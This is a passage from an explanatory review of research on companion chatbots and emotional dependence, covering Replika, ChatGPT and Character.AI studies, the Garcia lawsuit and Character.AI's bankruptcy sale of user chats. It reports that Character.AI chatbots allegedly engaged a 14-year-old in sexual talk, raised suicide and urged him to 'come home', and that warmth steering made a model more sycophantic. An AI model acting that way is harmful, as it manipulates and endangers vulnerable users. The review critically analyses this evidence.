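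In 2021, Replika also used scripts that clinical psychologists had written for common therapeutic exchanges, and it referred users to crisis lines when they used words associated with suicide or abuse. These features may account for part of any benefit, so the result may not apply to chatbots that lack them.

Among the other students, 23% said Replika had stimulated their human relationships and 8% said it had displaced them. Among the thirty, 37% reported stimulation and 13% displacement. Stimulation was nearly three times as common as displacement in both groups, but most of the other students (69%) reported neither. People may also be slow to notice that they are seeing less of their friends, or reluctant to blame something they like. One student wrote of feeling dependent on Replika for their mental health. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of harm, but warned that selection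 bias meant the positive findings needed further study.

In November 2025 the same journal published a critical response by Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz. According to the University of Vermont, they argued that Maples and colleagues had left out how Replika was marketed and used, and had accepted the company's account too readily. 404 Media also pointed out that Maples runs an educational AI company. Both points are reasons to want an independent replication, but neither is evidence that the thirty students were lying.

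### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in federal court. Her complaint alleged that over about ten months he had become dependent on the platform's chatbots, especially one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from other people, gave up basketball and looked for other devices when his parents took his phone away. According to the complaint, he wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Garcia also alleged that chatbots had engaged him in sexual conversations, that one had brought up suicide with him, and that in their last exchange it had urged him to come home to it.

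Garcia argued that the product was defective and that the company had failed to warn families about it. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her suit and those of families in other states, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. The companies did not disclose the terms.

A single case can still show what a chatbot wrote to a child, through chat logs, and what the child felt at the time, through a journal. If the complaint is accurate, Sewell was emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The Stanford surveys and the Replika study excluded anyone under 18, so they could not have detected such dependence in someone his age.

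The case cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. A therapist diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder some months after he started using Character.AI, and these problems could have been a result of his use, a reason for it, or both. A single case also cannot show how often chatbot use contributes to suicide, because some of a platform's millions of young users will die by suicide for unrelated reasons. The thirty students who credited Replika with their survival were making the same kind of judgment about cause as Garcia, so both claims should be held to the same standard of evidence.

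### Age limits, bankruptcy and the sale of the chats

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, then removed the feature in late November. This safety measure also separated some teenagers from characters they depended on, but Character.AI, unlike Luka in 2023, gave about four weeks' warning. In 2026 it outlined further measures, including directing users who expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm to mental health resources, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

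The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) named Disney as the opening bidder for certain assets and invited offers for the rest, so adult users now also faced the possible loss of their characters. In the first survey of the second Stanford study, participants rated the statement that they would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available at 4.97 out of 7 on average, which is mild agreement. Their average rating for feeling out of touch after a while without them was 3.54, slightly below the midpoint. Most users would probably get over a shutdown without much trouble, but these averages don't show how the most dependent users would cope.

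The company has mainly offered these users continuity. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models, and that existing users would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). It valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, of which $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney would pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims. The announcement describes no counselling or other help for anyone who loses a companion.

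Keeping the characters available means handing over users' conversations to a buyer, and regulators objected to that. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) describes a challenge by 42 attorneys general to the proposed terms. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed suicidal thoughts or eating disorders with characters posing as therapists. The buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the bidder's opening $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on it.

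The company now says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or their data to the buyer, which meets one of the objections. It also says the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy standards, but it has not said whether adults could force the buyer to delete their chats. A user who has confided in a character for years might also find that character much less familiar after deleting the history.

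The hearing on the sale moved from 3 and 4 December 2026 to 7 and 8 December. As of 5 December the judge had not approved either transaction. The company expected to complete both around the end of the month.

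## Experiments on ChatGPT and on chatbots built to seek a relationship

The Stanford researchers could examine only the chats that Character.AI users chose to donate, whereas OpenAI holds its users' conversations. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million of these conversations for affective use, meaning use that involves emotional expression, support or affection. They also ran a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab, because usage records alone cannot show how a chatbot affects people. OpenAI employees led the usage analysis, so the company was studying its own product.

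### Affective use among heavy ChatGPT users

To protect users' privacy, only a language model read the conversations, answering set questions about each one. Five broad classifiers checked for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and dependence. If one of them found a sign, the model moved on to narrower classifiers, 20 in all, which checked for details such as whether the user expressed affection or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey". Phang and colleagues expected some mistakes and treated the results as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT.

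The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud in real time. They followed a group of heavy users, adding anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on a given day, and compared them with a random sample of the mode's users. Heavy users triggered every classifier more often, and a few more than twice as often.

Even among heavy users, affective use was concentrated in a small group. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users who spoke mainly English triggered a typical classifier for affective use in less than 1% of their conversations. The classifiers fired regularly only for the top tenth, and for a few people they fired in more than half of conversations. Because the sample was limited to heavy users, the share among all ChatGPT users is probably much smaller. Over three months, most heavy users' rates stayed level or fell, while those of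 a small minority rose. The records do not show whether ChatGPT or something in these people's lives caused the rise.

The researchers also received 4,076 survey replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users and the other respondents gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared as a pop-up on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who never used the site. The survey was most useful as a check on the classifiers. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often.

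In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice chats three to ten times as often as text chats. Speaking may make conversations more emotional, or people who want an emotional conversation may choose to speak. In the trial, where participants did not choose their mode, text conversations were more emotional than voice conversations. Much of the difference in everyday use may therefore come from who uses voice mode and what they use it for.

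### The MIT trial

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 adults in the US and analysed the 981 who completed the study. Participants had to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type to ordinary ChatGPT, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging voice. They instructed the neutral voice to be formal and efficient, and the engaging voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions.

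They also randomly assigned the type of conversation, which made nine combinations. A third of participants could talk about anything. The rest received a daily prompt, either personal (what they were most grateful for) or non-personal (how historical events had shaped modern technology).

Across all nine groups, loneliness fell by about 0.08 points over the four weeks on a scale from 1 to 4. Socialising fell by about the same amount on a scale from 0 to 5. Average dependence and problematic use did not change significantly after the first week. The table shows how the groups differed at the end, after adjusting for starting scores, age, gender and time spent with the chatbot.

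| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialising | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice vs text | −0.04* | 0.01 | −0.07* | −0.03* |
| Engaging voice vs text | −0.03* | 0.03 | −0.11* | −0.04* |
| Non-personal vs open-ended | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Personal vs open-ended | 0.03* | −0.01 | −0.06* | −0.03* |
| Each standard deviation of extra daily time | 0.03* | −0.05* | 0.11* | 0.04* |

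*Statistically significant in this analysis (p < 0.05).

These are small differences. Even the largest is only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale.

People assigned to have personal conversations with the chatbot ended up slightly lonelier, but less dependent on it, than those who could talk about anything. Among people who spent a lot of time with ChatGPT, non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving. The dependence questionnaire may measure this reliance, since one of its items is "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available".

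The advantages of voice also shrank with heavier use. For each standard deviation of extra daily time, people with the neutral voice scored a further 0.05 points lower on socialising and 0.03 points higher on problematic use than text users.

The results for mode and conversation type are less secure than the asterisks in the table indicate. Fang and colleagues also fitted a model to all of the weekly surveys, and in that model none of these differences was significant, although the associations with time remained. The analysis in the table reports 4,896 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information a model has. Five records for each of 981 people, minus the nine quantities estimated, would give exactly that number. The analysis therefore seems to have counted every participant five times, which would make its margins of error about 2.2 times too small.

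With the wider margins, dependence would still be significantly lower with the engaging voice, but not with personal conversations. A further analysis in the paper, which added participants' personal characteristics, shows the same pattern. The finding that personal conversations reduce dependence is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test in another trial.

### Which of the results are causal

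Participants were randomly assigned a mode and a conversation type, so the trial allows causal conclusions about both. They chose for themselves how long to use ChatGPT, so it doesn't allow causal conclusions about time. Those who used ChatGPT longest were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent, but, as in the Character.AI surveys, something else in their lives could explain both their longer use and these outcomes. People who had been lonelier at the start also showed more signs of affective use in their conversations during the trial.

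The trial also cannot show that ChatGPT made people less lonely or less sociable on average, because every participant used a chatbot and no comparison group went without one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year might explain both changes.

Adjusting for time also complicates the comparison between modes, because the mode affected how long people stayed. Participants with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.35. Comparing people who each spent six minutes therefore means comparing a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user, who might be more dependent for reasons unrelated to using text. And if an engaging voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, the adjustment hides part of the voice's harm. Comparing the groups as assigned, without this adjustment, would better show which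 mode leaves people more dependent. The adjustment also relies on an estimate of the time text users spent.

The starting scores for dependence and problematic use date from the end of the first week, so the analysis cannot detect an effect that appeared in the first few days and then stayed constant.

Another weakness is that the results leave out more than 60% of the people who enrolled. Some dropped out, and the researchers excluded others for skipping tasks or using the wrong mode. If one version of the chatbot put off a particular kind of person, the remaining groups would no longer be equivalent.

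### Five levels of relationship-seeking

The MIT trial varied the voice and the topic, but its engaging voice differed from text in both medium and personality. Kirk and colleagues varied relationship-seeking itself, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. In their study, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

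The researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processes text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They could apply it at five strengths, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (intensely warm). In simulated tests, users who asked the chatbot to change its manner could easily override written instructions but hardly changed the vector's effect. However, the vector also made the model more sycophantic, so some of the apparent effect of warmth may come from flattery.

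Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure a person gets from something, and "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the chatbot was, and the researchers used these ratings to measure liking. They measured wanting with separation distress, their weekly measure of sadness. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

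In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because participants had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

Separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with chatbots that sought a relationship more strongly. Over the month it was 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. At the end, people who had talked to the warm versions said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. But most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. They were still distressed at separation, though this may not mean that they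 had wanted the chatbot steadily more all month.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5, while the most intense version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 existing models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 was at about +0.28. If the +0.5 peak carries over to other models, ordinary assistants were already approaching the level that produces the most attachment.

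Participants could also choose to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44% did. Averaged across settings, people with the warm versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with the cold ones. This result somewhat weakens the case that warmth increases attachment, because it comes from the only measure of attachment based on what people did.

Just after a conversation, the warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold ones, a slight benefit that also faded. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out a large average benefit or harm from warmth. The results do not show how using either kind of chatbot compares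 with using none.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy. Emotional conversations left people with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) and raised reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points. Two differences between the studies could explain why Fang and colleagues reported lower dependence for personal conversations in their MIT trial. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included acting on the chatbot's advice, which is more natural after discussing one's own problems than after discussing policy. The comparison group in the MIT trial could also talk about anything, including personal matters.

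### One extra person in 23

Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking and wanting each rose or fell, because averages can hide people in whom the two moved in different directions. For 23.0%, liking fell while separation distress rose, which the researchers describe as a signal of dependency formation. The odds of showing this pattern were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking versions as with relationship-avoiding ones. The researchers estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 exposed to the relationship-seeking versions instead of the relationship-avoiding ones.

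An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, so it takes a base rate to get from 1.28 to 23. The article gives the rate for all participants but not for each group. A rate of 20.8% with the cold versions fits both published figures:

1. A probability of 20.8% corresponds to odds of 0.208 ÷ 0.792 = 0.263.
2. Multiplying by the odds ratio gives 0.263 × 1.28 = 0.336.
3. Odds of 0.336 correspond to a probability of 0.336 ÷ 1.336 = 25.2%.
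4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

About 21 people in 100 showed the pattern with a cold chatbot and about 25 in 100 with a warm one. The two rates average 23.0%.

The extra person is not necessarily dependent in any ordinary sense. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so it would count someone whose separation distress rose slightly while their liking for the chatbot fell slightly. Separation distress rose for 68% of all participants, including those whose liking did not fall. The warm versions may therefore have produced more cases mainly because people came to like them less, which is hardly a sign of danger by itself. The statistical evidence was also fairly weak (one-sided p = 0.025). The effect was stronger for people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, which is also closer to how people use companion chatbots.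 This group had one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold chatbot.

### Short-term relief from loneliness

The best experimental evidence for a benefit comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot they believed was human. The companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, and more than YouTube. People had underestimated how much it would help. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 participants, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the survey, but the results held when they included them.

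In a further week-long experiment, a companion chatbot reduced loneliness throughout. Another experiment compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a very limited chatbot. Relief from loneliness depended more on whether people felt heard than on how well the chatbot handled the conversation.

These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues, who also found a short-lived lift in mood. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a review that covers some of his own experiments, De Freitas (2026) notes that the benefit lasted through the week but did not build up from one session to the next. This fits Dunn's point that feeling good in the moment does not guarantee long-term good, though feeling better for even one evening is still a benefit, especially for someone with nobody to call.

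The review also describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness-oriented companion chatbot became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without one. This is evidence that the benefit can last longer, though perhaps only with chatbots designed for well-being. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

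### Replika against word games

Unlike the MIT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had a control group whose task did not involve a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week and provided time-stamped screenshots as proof.

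Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships. After a week, Replika users reported a greater wish for company and support than the word-game players (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale), but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial would probably have missed any effect much smaller than half a standard deviation. The health effects that Kirk and colleagues measured were all below a tenth of a standard deviation. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic change in three weeks, for better or worse, but provides little evidence about a slight one. Participants had not sought out a companion, so they may respond differently from people who download Replika because they are lonely.

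People who wanted more social connection at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends, mostly good ones. But their scores on the separate social health questionnaire were no different. They may have noticed effects that the questionnaire missed, or people who like a chatbot may attribute more effects to it.

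Another claim is that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. It could plausibly come from the trial, since Guingrich and Graziano asked participants four weeks later whether they had continued their assigned activity. But they had predicted only that Replika would not be more habit-forming than the games, and a result consistent with that prediction could simply mean that the two were equal. The paper's abstract reports no finding about habits, and the stronger claim remains unconfirmed. Even if it is true, it would not settle much about dependence, because a person can have a daily habit, such as playing Wordle, without feeling distress when they miss a day.
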